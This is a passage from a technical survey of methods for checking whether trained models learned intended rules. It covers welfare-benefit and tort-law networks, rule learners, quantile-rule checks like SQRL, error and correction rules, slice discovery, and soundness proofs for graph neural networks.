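| 50,000 type B cases | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The networks in the first row score 99% on the ordinary test, but their patient-distance score is what a network would get by ignoring distance. Their age-gender score is a little above 42.5%, so age has some influence on their output. Applicants who fail only on age or distance make up a sixth of the type B test, so they can account for at most 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on it. The networks must also have misclassified many applicants for other reasons.

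The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Training on twenty times as much type A data raised the scores on the dedicated tests to only 60% and 64%, while training on 2,400 type B cases raised them to about 86%. But on the type A test, the networks trained on 2,400 type B cases did worse than those trained on 2,400 type A cases. An engineer who used that test to choose between them would pick the type A networks, which ignore the distance condition.

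Bench-Capon's original networks showed the same problem in a milder form. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% on type A cases whether it was trained on type A or type B data. After training on type B data, it responded to age with the correct five-year difference between men and women, but it set both age limits 15 years too low. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000 type B cases set the limits correctly.

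That result also shows that networks of this size can represent both conditions. As a further check, Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and all the noise features. Networks with two or three hidden layers then learned both remaining conditions from 50,000 type A cases and scored at least 98% on each dedicated test. With only two conditions, a refused applicant can fail at most two, compared with one in type B data.

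### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two real articles of the Dutch civil code, which specify when a person must repair damage suffered by someone else. The person's act must have caused the damage, been unlawful, and been *imputable* to the person. An act is imputable if it was the person's fault, or if the law or common opinion makes the person answerable for it. If the act violated a statutory duty, that duty must have been meant to prevent that kind of damage. Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them carry a duty to repair.

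The networks learned from 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair. Those with three hidden layers scored 98.2% on a general test. The dedicated test for imputability contains the 128 cases that meet every other condition. Of these, 112 have at least one ground for imputing the act, so the correct output is 1. The other 16 have none, so the correct output is 0, but the networks' mean output was 0.875. Following their output would usually mean making people pay for damage that the law doesn't impute to them.

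The networks were still 91.5% accurate on this test, because always answering 1 would score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

The likely cause is again that too few training cases depend on the condition. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Each training set has 250 cases without the duty, which would include four or five of those 16 on average. Unlawfulness is the deciding condition in 56 of the 912, or about 15 per training set, and the networks handled it much better, with a mean output of 0.018 on those 56 cases. The contrast is smaller in the accuracy scores, which imply about 11 errors on the 16 imputability cases and 12 on the 56 unlawfulness cases. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which include nearly every possible case, applied both conditions almost perfectly.

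### When the rule learner misses the same condition

A comparison can't reveal a condition that is missing from both rule sets, as with the bank's guarantor rule. The networks missed the distance condition because the data had too few relevant cases. The reference rules usually come from the same data as the model, so a rule learner could miss the condition too.

Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, provide a good test of this argument. They used 2,400 type A cases for the same benefit, with distances on a larger scale. Bench-Capon was one of the team and knew the conditions, but the people who ran the learner did not. They gave 70% of the cases to CN2, an established rule learner that uses sequential covering. It returned six rules, given here in simplified notation:

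```
IF capital > 2900 THEN refuse
IF age <= 59 THEN refuse
IF absent = yes THEN refuse
IF spouse = no THEN refuse
IF paid_year_4 = no AND paid_year_2 = no THEN refuse
IF age > 89 THEN refuse
```

These rules were 99% accurate on the remaining cases. The first five are correct or nearly so, and the last is spurious. The distance condition requires two rules, one for in-patients and one for out-patients, and CN2 found neither. It also missed the higher age limit for men. The learning data contain men aged 60 to 64 who were refused, but all of them also failed another condition, so no rule needed to include sex.

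CN2 and Bench-Capon's networks missed overlapping but different sets of conditions. Both missed the distance condition, so comparing their rules would not reveal that gap. CN2 did find that applicants under 60 are refused, which two of the three networks had missed, so the age rule could reveal a real gap. The networks did better on contributions. A network can represent "at least four of five" as a simple sum, but a rule learner of this kind needs ten separate rules, one for each pair of unpaid years, and CN2 found only one of them.

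Even the age gap might not appear if the investigator extracts rules using only the recorded cases. By Bench-Capon's calculation, about 700 of the 2,400 applicants are too young. A network that ignores age and distance but applies the other four conditions would still refuse about 97% of them, and a rule learner would probably induce "under 60, refuse" from its outputs. The network would break the age rule only for the remaining 19 or so, who meet the other four conditions. A method such as Craven's TREPAN could generate more applicants like these and query the network about them. That would help with age, but not with distance, which CN2's rules don't mention.

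The distance condition is also difficult because it resembles the XOR task on which C5.0 found no rules in the experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. Whether a long distance counts for or against an applicant depends on the patient type, so neither feature is useful alone. Bench-Capon ran into this problem when trying to derive rules from a network. He reversed the training data, so that a network took the outcome as its input and returned a value for each feature. A value near 0.5 suggested that the feature was uninformative. Being married to the patient scored 0.995, but distance scored 0.56 and in-patient status 0.41. Two noise features ranked above the applicant's sex.

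Other symbolic learners missed different conditions. HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions, found no contributions rule, but Možina and colleagues credit it with the distance rule for out-patients. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) reviews further attempts, including one that used association rules, which record features that often occur together. Its designers removed the noise features and divided age into the legally relevant ranges beforehand, but distance still caused difficulties. An investigator could pool the rules from several learners to get a more complete reference set. Pooling those from CN2 and HeRo would have recovered half of the distance condition.

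The same review lists *PADUA* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, 2009) among the papers that used the 1993 data, but *PADUA* deals with a different benefit, which helps retired people with housing costs. That benefit has no distance condition, so the paper can't show whether its method would have found one. The benefit does require contributions in three of the last five years, and this condition again led to an error. In *PADUA*, two programs argue about an applicant, each citing association rules from its own records. After 30 moves, they wrongly awarded the benefit to an applicant who had paid in only two of the five years. They reached the right decision when they first settled the contributions question in a separate debate, but somebody had to specify that the contribution features belonged together.

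Wardeh and colleagues designed PADUA for benefit offices that see different kinds of cases and make different mistakes. In their main experiment, a third of each office's records were wrong. One office had awarded the benefit to men who were too young, and the other had been too generous to applicants living abroad. PADUA classified about 93% to 96% of cases correctly, depending on which office's program argued for the award. Ordinary decision trees trained on the combined records did about as well, at 91% and 96%, so most of the gain probably came from having both sets of records. This suggests inducing the reference rules from records the model was not trained on. If applicants at another office more often fail only because of distance, a rule learner may find the condition in that office's records.

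### Tests and explanations from experts

Steging and colleagues propose dedicated test sets as a method for checking any model. An investigator first confirms that the model's overall accuracy is high enough to make further checks worthwhile. Experts then design test sets for the conditions they care about, and the investigator examines the model's outputs on them. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time using inputs with known correct outputs. The method needs no rule learner, so it can expose a gap that both rule sets would miss.

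This method works only if somebody already knows the condition. To isolate it, the experts also have to know all the other conditions, since every test case must meet them. Building type B training data takes the same knowledge. Bench-Capon warned in 1993 that without this knowledge, nobody could tell that the four conditions the networks had found were "not in fact the whole story". Steging and colleagues don't yet offer a general procedure for constructing the test sets.

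A follow-up paper, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021), applied the popular explanation tools SHAP and LIME to such networks. The tools showed which features affected the decisions, but they are no substitute for checking the rule itself, because a network could be accurate and use the relevant features while still applying the wrong rule. The group's later work includes *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023) and, for language models, *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025).

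Možina and colleagues ask less of the expert, who only has to explain individual decisions. Their system repeatedly splits the learning data, trains on one part and tests on the other, and selects the case it misclassifies most often. The expert gives a reason for the correct decision, such as "the distance was too great for an in-patient". The system must find a rule that covers this case and includes the features the expert named. This makes the distance condition much easier to learn, because the system no longer has to discover that distance and patient type belong in the same rule.

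After seven explanations, the system had found both distance rules, with a threshold of 735 instead of 750, and the spurious rule about applicants over 89 had disappeared. The new rules misclassified only one of 720 test cases. An investigator could use this method to improve the reference rules before comparing them with a model's. But the system requests help only with cases it misclassifies, and it stops when it finds no more. It never requested help with men aged 60 to 64, because its rules already refused them for other reasons, and the final rules still lack the higher age limit for men.

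The same caution applies to newer symbolic learners. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues (2025) used the tort law and welfare datasets that Steging and colleagues had released. A language model wrote a description of each case, a neural network extracted the features from it, and a symbolic program used those features to learn rules with exceptions. They report that the system performs about as well as leading classifiers on accuracy and other standard measures. But the earlier tort law networks scored 98% while largely ignoring imputability, so such scores can't establish that the learned rules are complete.

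It is unclear how often real data hide conditions in this way. Bench-Capon suggested that people with no chance of getting a benefit seldom apply, so refused applicants may fail only one or two conditions, making real data look more like type B data. This assumes that applicants understand the rules. Real data also contain many wrong decisions. Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that officials may decide more than 20% of routine benefit cases wrongly. At a 20% error rate, 2,400 records would contain 480 wrong decisions, while only about 25 cases in Bench-Capon's data depended on age or distance.

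## Checking rules from data against a model's predictions

An investigator can count how often a model's predictions break a reference rule, such as the bank's guarantor rule, without extracting rules from the model. This avoids the risk that extraction drops a condition.

*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) automates this check with a system called SQRL, short for "statistical quantile rule learning". In one of its examples, EfficientPS, then a leading model for recognizing objects in street scenes, mistakenly drew a box across the whole picture and labelled it a car. Cars obviously aren't that shape, but nobody could write down every such common-sense rule, so SQRL learns them from the training data.

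### Quantile rules

The basic form of rule is

P(a ≤ φ(X)) = 1 − δ

where X is a random case, φ(X) is some number calculated from it, and a is a threshold. If δ is 0.02, then 98% of cases have a value of at least a. A two-sided rule adds an upper bound, b. To get both bounds for the aspect ratio of 10,000 cars, one can sort the cars by aspect ratio, drop the lowest 100 and the highest 100, and take the range of the rest. From KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, SQRL learned

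`IF object = car THEN 0.07 < aspect ratio < 2.77`

The label is in the body of this rule, so the rule describes what cars look like. A model violates it by predicting "car" for an object whose shape is outside the range. A quantile rule allows exceptions, unlike rules that a model must obey on every possible input. It is correct for the training data by construction, so nobody has to check it, but the bounds may be too loose to catch any mistakes.

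The number φ(X) can also describe a whole batch of cases. SQRL takes a logical rule such as "if smoker, then heart disease" and calculates its F1 score on each batch:

F1 = 2 × confidence × recall / (confidence + recall)

Recall here is the share of patients with heart disease the rule covers. SQRL then learns the range that contains the F1 score for 98% of batches.

### From a schema to a set of rules

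The user starts with a rule schema, which has the same role as ILASP's mode bias. The schema specifies the permitted labels and statistics, the form of the rule and the percentage of the data for which the rule must hold. SQRL turns every combination into an abstract rule with blanks for the bounds, such as "if car, then aspect ratio between __ and __", and fills them in from the training data.

This exhaustive search avoids two weaknesses of greedy learners. SQRL can find two conditions that are useful only together, provided the schema allows pairs. It also doesn't remove cases as it searches, so the bank's guarantor rule would keep all 50 of its applicants. However, the search produces a very large number of rules, which grows quickly with the number of statistics allowed in each.

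Bounds learned from one sample may not hold in another, so SQRL calculates them again on a validation set and compares the two ranges:

Jaccard = (length of the overlap) / (length of the range that spans both)

If the training data give a range of 0.5 to 2.5 and the validation data give 0.6 to 2.6, the overlap is 1.9 and the span is 2.1, so the index is 1.9 / 2.1, or 0.90. SQRL keeps a rule only if this index is above a chosen limit.

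### Violations in five tasks

Naik and colleagues tested SQRL on five kinds of model:

- For heart disease, the rules combined 52 yes-or-no features from patient records.
- For image classification, they combined 16 features that people had marked in each picture, such as pose and background.
- For object detection, they used six measurements of each box, singly and in pairs, which gave 36 rules for each of seven classes.
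- For intensive care records, where a model fills in missing measurements, there was one range for each of 35 measurements.
- For the sentiment of financial news, the rules used 26 scores from two other networks, which rate a sentence's emotions and topics.

| Task | Model | Rules generated | Rules kept | Violations | Violations per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | FT-Transformer | 292,129 | 400 | 26,083 | 389.29 per batch of 4,096 patients |
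| Image classification | ResNet-34 | 73,032 | 340 | 7,716 | 42.62 per batch of 256 images |
| Object detection in rain | EfficientPS | 252 | 252 | 8,108 | 16.21 per image |
| Missing measurements | SAITS | 35 | 35 | 157,772 | 197.46 per patient |
| Sentiment | FinBERT | 7,878 | 158 | 578 | 0.59 per sentence |

The totals aren't comparable between tasks, because they depend on how many rules and cases there are.

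### How many violations to expect

A rule that holds for 98% of the data has exceptions in the other 2%, and a perfect model would reproduce them. The number to expect is therefore

expected violations = δ × (number of cases the rule covers)

At a rate of 2%, the expected count on 10,000 correct labels is 200. The standard deviation is about 14 (√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)), so counts from about 170 to 230 are consistent with chance. A count of 500, about 300 more than expected, would suggest a gap in what the model learned. If hundreds of rules are checked, a few will exceed the chance range by luck.

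However, finding 200 violations doesn't show that the model is correct. If a rule predicts a yes-or-no label, the model's predictions might violate it in 200 cases where it holds and match it in all 200 true exceptions. The model would then make 400 errors, even though the number of violations is exactly as expected.

By this calculation, the clearest excess in the table is in the intensive care records. Each patient has 35 measurements over 48 hours, or 1,680 values, so about 34 should fall outside the ranges. The model's count is 197, nearly six times as many. Doctors don't choose at random when to take a measurement, so the missing values may differ somewhat from the recorded ones, but the excess is large.

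For object detection, 36 rules apply to each box, and a correct box should break 2% of them on average, or 0.72 rules. On KITTI validation images, EfficientPS averaged 7.80 violations per image, about as many as 11 correct boxes would produce. On dry-weather images from Cityscapes, a different driving dataset, it averaged 15.34, about as many as 21 would. Naik and colleagues don't report the number of boxes per image, so we can't tell from these counts whether EfficientPS broke the rules more often than correct boxes would. SQRL also learned its bounds from KITTI, so correct boxes in Cityscapes might break them more than 2% of the time.

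The batch rules have a different problem, which is that even the best possible model can violate them. For heart disease, a 2% violation rate would mean eight violations per batch out of a possible 400, but the model averaged 389. Suppose 70% of smokers over sixty have heart disease and nothing else in the records separates them from the other 30%. The most accurate model would then predict "ill" for all of them. In its predictions, the rule "if smoker and over sixty, then ill" has a confidence of 100% instead of 70%, which can push the rule's F1 score out of the range learned from the labels. The model would then violate the rule in nearly every batch. This probably explains many of the violations, since the heart disease labels are hard to predict. The total also implies 67 batches of 4,096 patients from a test set of about 14,000, so it counts each patient about 20 times.

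Comparing how often the model and the true labels break a rule on the same test cases is safer than assuming a 2% violation rate. If the labels break a rule 350 times because the new data differ from the training data, a good model should be expected to break it 350 times too. Naik and colleagues report violations only for the models' predictions.

They also argue that SQRL will seldom pick up accidental patterns. For example, photographs often show dogs outdoors, but not in 98% of cases. This argument works for rules about single cases, but for batch rules the 98% refers to batches. Even if only 80% of dogs are outdoors, the F1 score of "if outdoors, then dog" can stay within a narrow range in nearly every batch, and SQRL can learn that range.

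Some individual rules pick out errors very well. In object detection, 92% of the predictions that broke one rule about the size and position of pedestrians were wrong. Once the rule has proved reliable on labelled images, it can flag likely errors in new, unlabelled ones.

### Adapting a model at test time

Naik and colleagues also used the rules to adjust models after training. For a rule that requires φ(X) to be at least a, the penalty is

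penalty = 0 if φ(X) ≥ a, and otherwise the smaller of a − φ(X) and 1

The loss is the average penalty over all the rules. It doesn't use true labels, so SQRL can adjust the model on the test cases, which is called test-time adaptation. SQRL changes only the batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. The table compares SQRL's results with the best result from other adaptation methods, which don't use rules. Higher values are better except for squared error.

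| Task | Measure | Before | After SQRL | Best other method | Violations removed by SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ranking score (AUC) | 80.10 | 80.12 | 80.10 | 38.1% |
| Image classification | Accuracy | 80.47% | 80.51% | 80.51% | 22.2% |
| Object detection in rain | Average precision | 25.49 | 27.01 | 25.70 | 31.4% |
| Missing measurements | Squared error (× 1,000) | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 68.7% |
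| Sentiment | Accuracy | 84.02% | 86.08% | 86.08% | 15.7% |

The intensive care model improved most, with a 32% lower error and 68.7% fewer violations. But another method lowered the error almost as much while removing only 12.7% of the violations, so the rules may not account for most of the improvement. For heart disease, removing over a third of the violations hardly changed the ranking score, which suggests that most of those violations were not errors. When Naik and colleagues adjusted the whole heart disease model instead of a few layers, violations fell by 31% but predictions got worse, with the ranking score dropping to 71.17.

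### Later models

These scores describe models from 2023 and earlier. The closest later test is in *TorchQL* (Naik et al., 2023), by the same four researchers and Adam Stein. *TorchQL* lets people write rules as database queries and run them on a model's outputs. One query found objects that OneFormer, a newer vision model, detected in two consecutive video frames but not in the third. In 71 of the 113 cases with labels, the model really had missed an object. Another query flagged vehicles with implausible speeds, with the 99th percentile as the limit. All 36 flagged frames with labels contained an error.

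These two queries found only 5.1% and 2.6% of the model's known errors, so a model can pass such checks and still make many mistakes. *TorchQL* also covers a language model, Mistral-7B, but the rules for that model only require an answer to be an integer or a valid date, and don't test whether the model learned a pattern from its data.

### Learning rules for the errors

An investigator can also learn rules that predict when the model is wrong, instead of checking reference rules. DeltaXplainer would do this if it compared a model's predictions with the true labels. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) learned such rules for models that classify recorded movements. Its rules have the form "if the model predicts class *i* and any of these conditions holds, the prediction is an error", where a condition might be an unusual speed.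 People design the possible conditions, and the algorithm uses data to select the useful ones, as *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) explains.

*Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Phi-3, a small language model that translated word problems into equations. The rules typically flagged an answer when it had eight or nine equations, or when ten attempts at the same problem disagreed. A single setting controls how many false alarms the rule learner accepts. On a set of algebra problems, the rules flagged 36% of the answers. Sending only those to a stronger model, DeepSeek, raised accuracy from 75.2% to 87.8%. An earlier correction method that sent every answer to DeepSeek reached 92.7%. The rules can save money, but "too many equations" is a symptom and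 doesn't identify anything about algebra that Phi-3 failed to learn.

Conditions that describe the question can be more informative. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) studied ViLBERT answering questions about pictures and RoBERTa answering common-sense questions. They described each question by its words and by broader categories, so that "Texas" also counts as "American state". They kept only rules that were correct on at least 60% of held-out cases. The 404 rules for ViLBERT covered 14.1% of its errors, and the 81 rules for RoBERTa covered 60.8%.

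According to one rule, ViLBERT was wrong on 82.7% of "what" questions about letters. Many other rules concerned text in pictures, which suggested that the model couldn't read. Gao, Singh and Mooney used the rules to send such questions to a model that could. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.64% to 69.82%, because these questions made up 3.86% of the test.

Other rules exposed faults in the scoring. ViLBERT did badly on "where" questions partly because the test counted "field" as wrong when the expected answer was "soccer field". An error rule can therefore reflect a weakness in the labels or the scoring method rather than in the model.

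### Slice discovery with planted gaps

A slice is a group of cases that share some attributes, and slice discovery means finding the slices on which a model does badly. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera (2025), in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, used inductive logic programming to find such slices. They planted the weak slices themselves, so they knew which slices the rules should describe.

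Their first dataset, Super-CLEVR, consists of computer-generated pictures of vehicles. They made 10,000 training images with three to six vehicles each. They limited five of the 21 vehicle types to 0.05% of all vehicles each, or between 15 and 30 examples per type. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv5, to sort vehicles into broader classes. The 2,500 validation images contained all 21 types equally often.

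Rarity alone did not cause errors. When similar vehicles belonged to the same class, the detector had 100% recall for every class, meaning that it classified every vehicle correctly. It made errors when a rare vehicle looked like a common one in another class. For example, when utility bikes belonged to the class "urban bicycles" and mountain bikes to "sports bicycles", recall for urban bicycles fell to 80%.

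For each weak class, Collevati and colleagues treated images with a misclassified vehicle as positive examples and images without one as negative examples. Each image came with a list of facts about its vehicles, such as type, colour, material and direction. A typical rule, in simplified notation, was

`hard(Image) :- contains(Image, V), utility_bike(V), north(V).`

They ran three learners, Popper, FOLD-R++ and FastLAS, with many settings, and pooled the results. An attribute counted as part of the explanation for a class only if it appeared in at least a third of the rules for that class. For urban bicycles, 98.7% of the rules mentioned utility bikes, about a third specified facing north, and about a third specified facing south. They then generated 500 new images for each weak slice and trained the detector further. A second round covered only utility bikes facing north. The table shows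 recall for the most difficult set of classes.

| Class | Planted rare vehicle | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban bicycle | Utility bike | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Sports motorcycle | Dirtbike | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| Specialized bus | Articulated bus | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Offroad car | Pickup truck | 92% | 98% | 97% |

A repeat of the test used real photographs from ImageNet, with 500 training images for each of seven vehicle types and between 27 and 53 for each of four rare ones. GPT-4.1 described the photographs, and people corrected its descriptions. The rules pointed to all four rare types. Retraining with more photographs of those types raised accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%, though the model did slightly worse on vans.

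The rules clearly found the planted gaps, but how much they contributed to the repair is less clear. On ImageNet, the new photographs brought every type up to 500, and counting the training images would have been enough to show which types needed more. A comparison with the same number of new images chosen without the rules would have measured the rules' contribution. The same validation images were also used both to find the weak slices and to measure the improvement.

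The choice of learner mattered too. Popper missed three of the nine weak classes in Super-CLEVR and three of the four in ImageNet. FOLD-R++ found all nine in Super-CLEVR but missed one in ImageNet. FastLAS found all four in ImageNet but ran out of time on some of the larger Super-CLEVR samples. Someone using only Popper would have wrongly concluded that several weak classes had no pattern.

### Correction rules

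An error rule can also include a repair. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, define a correction rule as

X → δ

where X is a set of conditions and δ is an amount to add to the model's score. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in quantile rules.) The score lies between −1 and 1, and the model answers "yes" if it is positive.

In the bank example, suppose the 30 wrongly rejected applicants have scores between −0.4 and −0.1. The rule "guarantor → +0.5" then changes all 30 to approvals. The other 20 applicants with a guarantor already have positive scores, so their result stays the same. Two measures describe a correction:

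support = (errors corrected) / (all errors of that type)

confidence = (errors corrected) / (all predictions changed)

Both are 100% here. Applicants whose prediction stays the same don't count in the confidence, so the 20 who also qualify by income don't affect it. If wrongly and rightly rejected applicants had similar scores, any δ that corrected the wrong rejections would also overturn right ones, and the confidence would be low. Correction rules therefore leave out errors that a simple shift can't repair.

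The algorithm, CRMiner, lists every rule that meets chosen limits. Suzuki and colleagues allowed up to five conditions per rule and required at least 5% support and 90% confidence, then discarded rules whose confidence fell below 70% on separate data. In most of their tests, CRMiner found over 100 times as many rules as other methods.

A test of whether CRMiner's rules pointed to the right places used four datasets with ten planted regions each. Each region held 3% to 5% of the cases, and one of the two labels was scarce there in the training data. CRMiner's full list of rules matched the planted regions better than any other method's rules. That list was too long for a person to read, so the test also included shorter lists, made by grouping similar rules and keeping one from each group. Ten groups for each direction of correction were too few, but 50 were enough to beat the best competing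 method in almost all cases.

Suzuki and colleagues also used the rules to decide which 500 extra cases to collect for retraining. This improved accuracy on three datasets. On the fourth, a loan-default dataset called FICO, choosing cases at random worked better. They suspect that the model's errors there were spread over all kinds of applicants, so no short list of rules could describe them.

### Error rules and missing reference rules

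An engineer can use the error rule "pictures with a utility bike facing north are hard" to decide which pictures to collect, but the rule doesn't give the right answer for them. The reference rule "utility bikes are urban bicycles" gives that answer and could serve as a training constraint. But it wouldn't show that direction matters, because a utility bike is an urban bicycle whichever way it faces.

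Error rules can also reveal a gap that the reference rules miss, because they don't depend on a learner finding the right rule in the data. But learning them requires enough errors. Bench-Capon's network that ignored both age and distance was wrong on only 15 of 2,000 ordinary test cases, far too few to distinguish two conditions from 52 irrelevant features.

Learning an error rule requires a true label for every case used. Learning a reference rule also requires labels, but an investigator can then count violations of it on any new cases, labeled or not.

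Finally, an error rule can't describe a difference that has not yet caused an error. The bank's second model, whose extracted rules approve applicants with a second signature, is right about all 1,000 applicants on file, so an error learner has no errors to learn from. Comparing the model's extracted rules with the reference rules does show the difference.

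## Rules that must hold on every input

Suppose the bank's second model approves people only if they meet the income rule or have a second signature. It would reject a low-income applicant who had a guarantor but no second signature. Counting violations in the records cannot reveal this, because no recorded applicant fits that description. To be certain that a model follows a rule, an investigator needs a proof that covers every possible applicant, including those not in the records.

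A rule is *sound* for a model if the model gives the rule's conclusion on every possible input that meets the rule's conditions. A set of rules is *complete* for a model if it gives every conclusion that the model gives. The guarantor rule is not sound for the bank's second model, although the rule and the model agree on every recorded applicant. The income rule is sound but not complete, because the model also approves people who have a second signature. The income and signature rules together are sound and complete, so they describe the model exactly.

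Fidelity on sampled inputs and counts of violations estimate how often a model follows a rule. A rule is sound only if the model follows it on every input. Agreement on a million sampled inputs doesn't establish soundness, because a single counterexample among the untested inputs would refute it.

### Knowledge graphs and planted rules

Much of the research on soundness concerns models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as `capitalOf(Paris, France)`. These graphs are very incomplete. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that over 93% of the people in Freebase, a large public graph, had no recorded place of birth. A completion model learns from the recorded facts and predicts missing ones.

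The usual test hides some facts at random and measures how well a model recovers them. This says little about rules, since nobody knows which rules, if any, connect the hidden facts to the remaining ones. Liu and colleagues therefore designed LogInfer, a method that plants known rules in a graph:

1. Choose a pattern, such as "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)", and fill in relations from the graph. Prefer rules whose conditions hold often.
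2. Apply each rule to the graph and collect a limited number of new conclusions. Put 80% of them in the training data, 10% in the validation data and 10% in the test data. The original graph also goes into the training data, so the model has the facts that support every test conclusion.
3. Add false facts that penalize a model for learning a simpler rule than the planted one.

To see why the third step matters, suppose the planted rule is "x is y's mother if x is y's parent and x gave birth to y". A model that had learned only "parents are mothers" would get every true test fact right. LogInfer can drop a condition from the planted rule, apply what is left, and use the wrong conclusions as false examples, which here would include fathers labelled as mothers.

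The planted rules don't have to make sense, because their purpose is to find out whether a model picks up a regularity in its data. One possible rule is "if x speaks y, then x is located in y".

Liu and colleagues found that eight completion systems did better on simple patterns than on rules with several linked conditions. A good score didn't always mean a system had learned the planted rule. RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, cannot represent "R implies S" in general, yet it did well on rules of that form. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned a two-way version instead, in which S also implies R.

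### Networks that more facts cannot dissuade

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, looked for proofs. They studied R-GCN, a common type of neural network for graphs. Each node in the network's graph has a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a *channel*. In every layer, the network recalculates a node's channels from its own numbers and those of its neighbours:

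new value = activation(bias + weighted own values + weighted sum of neighbours' values)

Each channel in the last layer stands for one possible conclusion, and the network predicts that conclusion if the channel's value reaches a threshold. Morris and colleagues also include nodes that stand for pairs of things, so that the network can predict relations.

Datalog is *monotonic*, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. A network with negative weights may not be, because a new neighbour can lower a node's value. Some of its channels may still be monotonic, most simply those that no negative weight can influence, directly or through earlier layers. Morris and colleagues also recognize cases where two negative effects cancel out.

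For a monotonic channel, a few tiny datasets are enough to check a rule. Take the rule

`cityIn(X, Y) :- capitalOf(X, Y).`

The investigator gives the network a dataset with the single fact `capitalOf(a, b)` and checks whether it predicts `cityIn(a, b)`. A second dataset, `capitalOf(a, a)`, covers the case where both variables are the same. If the network predicts correctly on both, the rule is sound. Any graph in which Paris is the capital of France contains a copy of the first dataset, and the rest of the graph cannot lower the score. If the network fails on either dataset, that dataset is a counterexample to the rule.

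### How added facts break a rule

For other channels, one can prove that *no* Datalog rule is sound. Suppose the fact that Paris is the capital of France gives "Paris is a city in France" a score of 5, the threshold is 1, and each extra neighbour of a certain kind contributes −0.01. With 401 such neighbours, the score is 5 − 4.01 = 0.99, and the network no longer predicts that Paris is a city in France. Paris is still the capital, so the rule that a country's capital is a city in that country is not sound. A rule with more conditions would fail in the same way, because its conditions contribute a fixed amount and the number of extra neighbours has no limit.

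Morris and colleagues call such a channel *unbounded*. In their proof for networks with several layers, they attach many identical new nodes to the start of a chain of links that ends at the node in question. The effect of the new nodes grows in proportion to their number, so with enough of them it outweighs everything else in each layer. If the effect is negative at the last layer, it pushes the score below any threshold. To find unbounded channels, they try 1,000 random combinations of starting properties and links and look for negative effects.

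### High accuracy without a sound rule

R-GCNs were trained on graphs with planted rules, first in the standard way and then with every negative weight set to zero during training, which makes all channels monotonic. Datasets marked "Extra examples" contain many more conclusions of the planted rules, added to make those rules as easy as possible to learn. WordNet is a graph of word meanings.

| Planted rules | Standard: accuracy | Standard: rules sound | No negative weights: accuracy | No negative weights: rules sound |
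|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, "R implies S" | 98.87% | 0% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, "R implies S", extra examples | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Freebase, "R implies S" | 92.21% | 0% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, "R implies S", extra examples | 98.87% | 0% | 99.67% | 52% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 0% | 98.11% | 91% |

Every channel in every standard network was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for these networks, whether or not anyone had planted it.

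The networks without negative weights were 99.67% accurate on Freebase with extra examples, but 48% of the planted rules were not sound for them. Extra facts never lower a score in such a network, so an accumulation of neighbours can't explain these failures. For each unsound rule, the networks failed on at least one tiny dataset containing only the rule's conditions, so they had not learned that those conditions are enough. They presumably reached the right answers on the test graph with help from other nearby facts.

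Removing all negative weights also prevents the model from learning exceptions. Morris and colleagues tested this on WordNet data that mixed ordinary planted rules with rules of the form "if R(x, y), then T(x, y), unless y has an S-link". As a compromise, they also tried setting only the smallest weights to zero after each round of training, until more than a chosen share of the channels were monotonic.

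| Training method | Accuracy | Ordinary planted rules sound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of channels monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Here, a larger number of sound rules went with lower accuracy. On two standard benchmarks without planted rules, though, accuracy was higher without negative weights, rising from 94.0% to 95.2% on WordNet and from 60.4% to 91.9% on NELL, a graph of facts collected from the web. Morris and colleagues warn that the validation data gave them little basis for choosing the thresholds on these benchmarks, so the large gain on NELL may be due more to a badly placed threshold than to the rules. How much accuracy is lost by requiring soundness seems to depend on whether the data contain exceptions that the network needs negative weights to express.

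### Averages and absurd rules

Many graph networks average their neighbours' values instead of adding them up. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, showed that this choice severely limits which rules can be sound, even without negative weights. If a person's only neighbour has some property, the average for that property is 1. With nine more neighbours that lack the property, the average falls to 0.1, and it approaches zero as more are added. A rule that relies on one particular neighbour can therefore be sound only if it would also hold when that neighbour had no properties at all.

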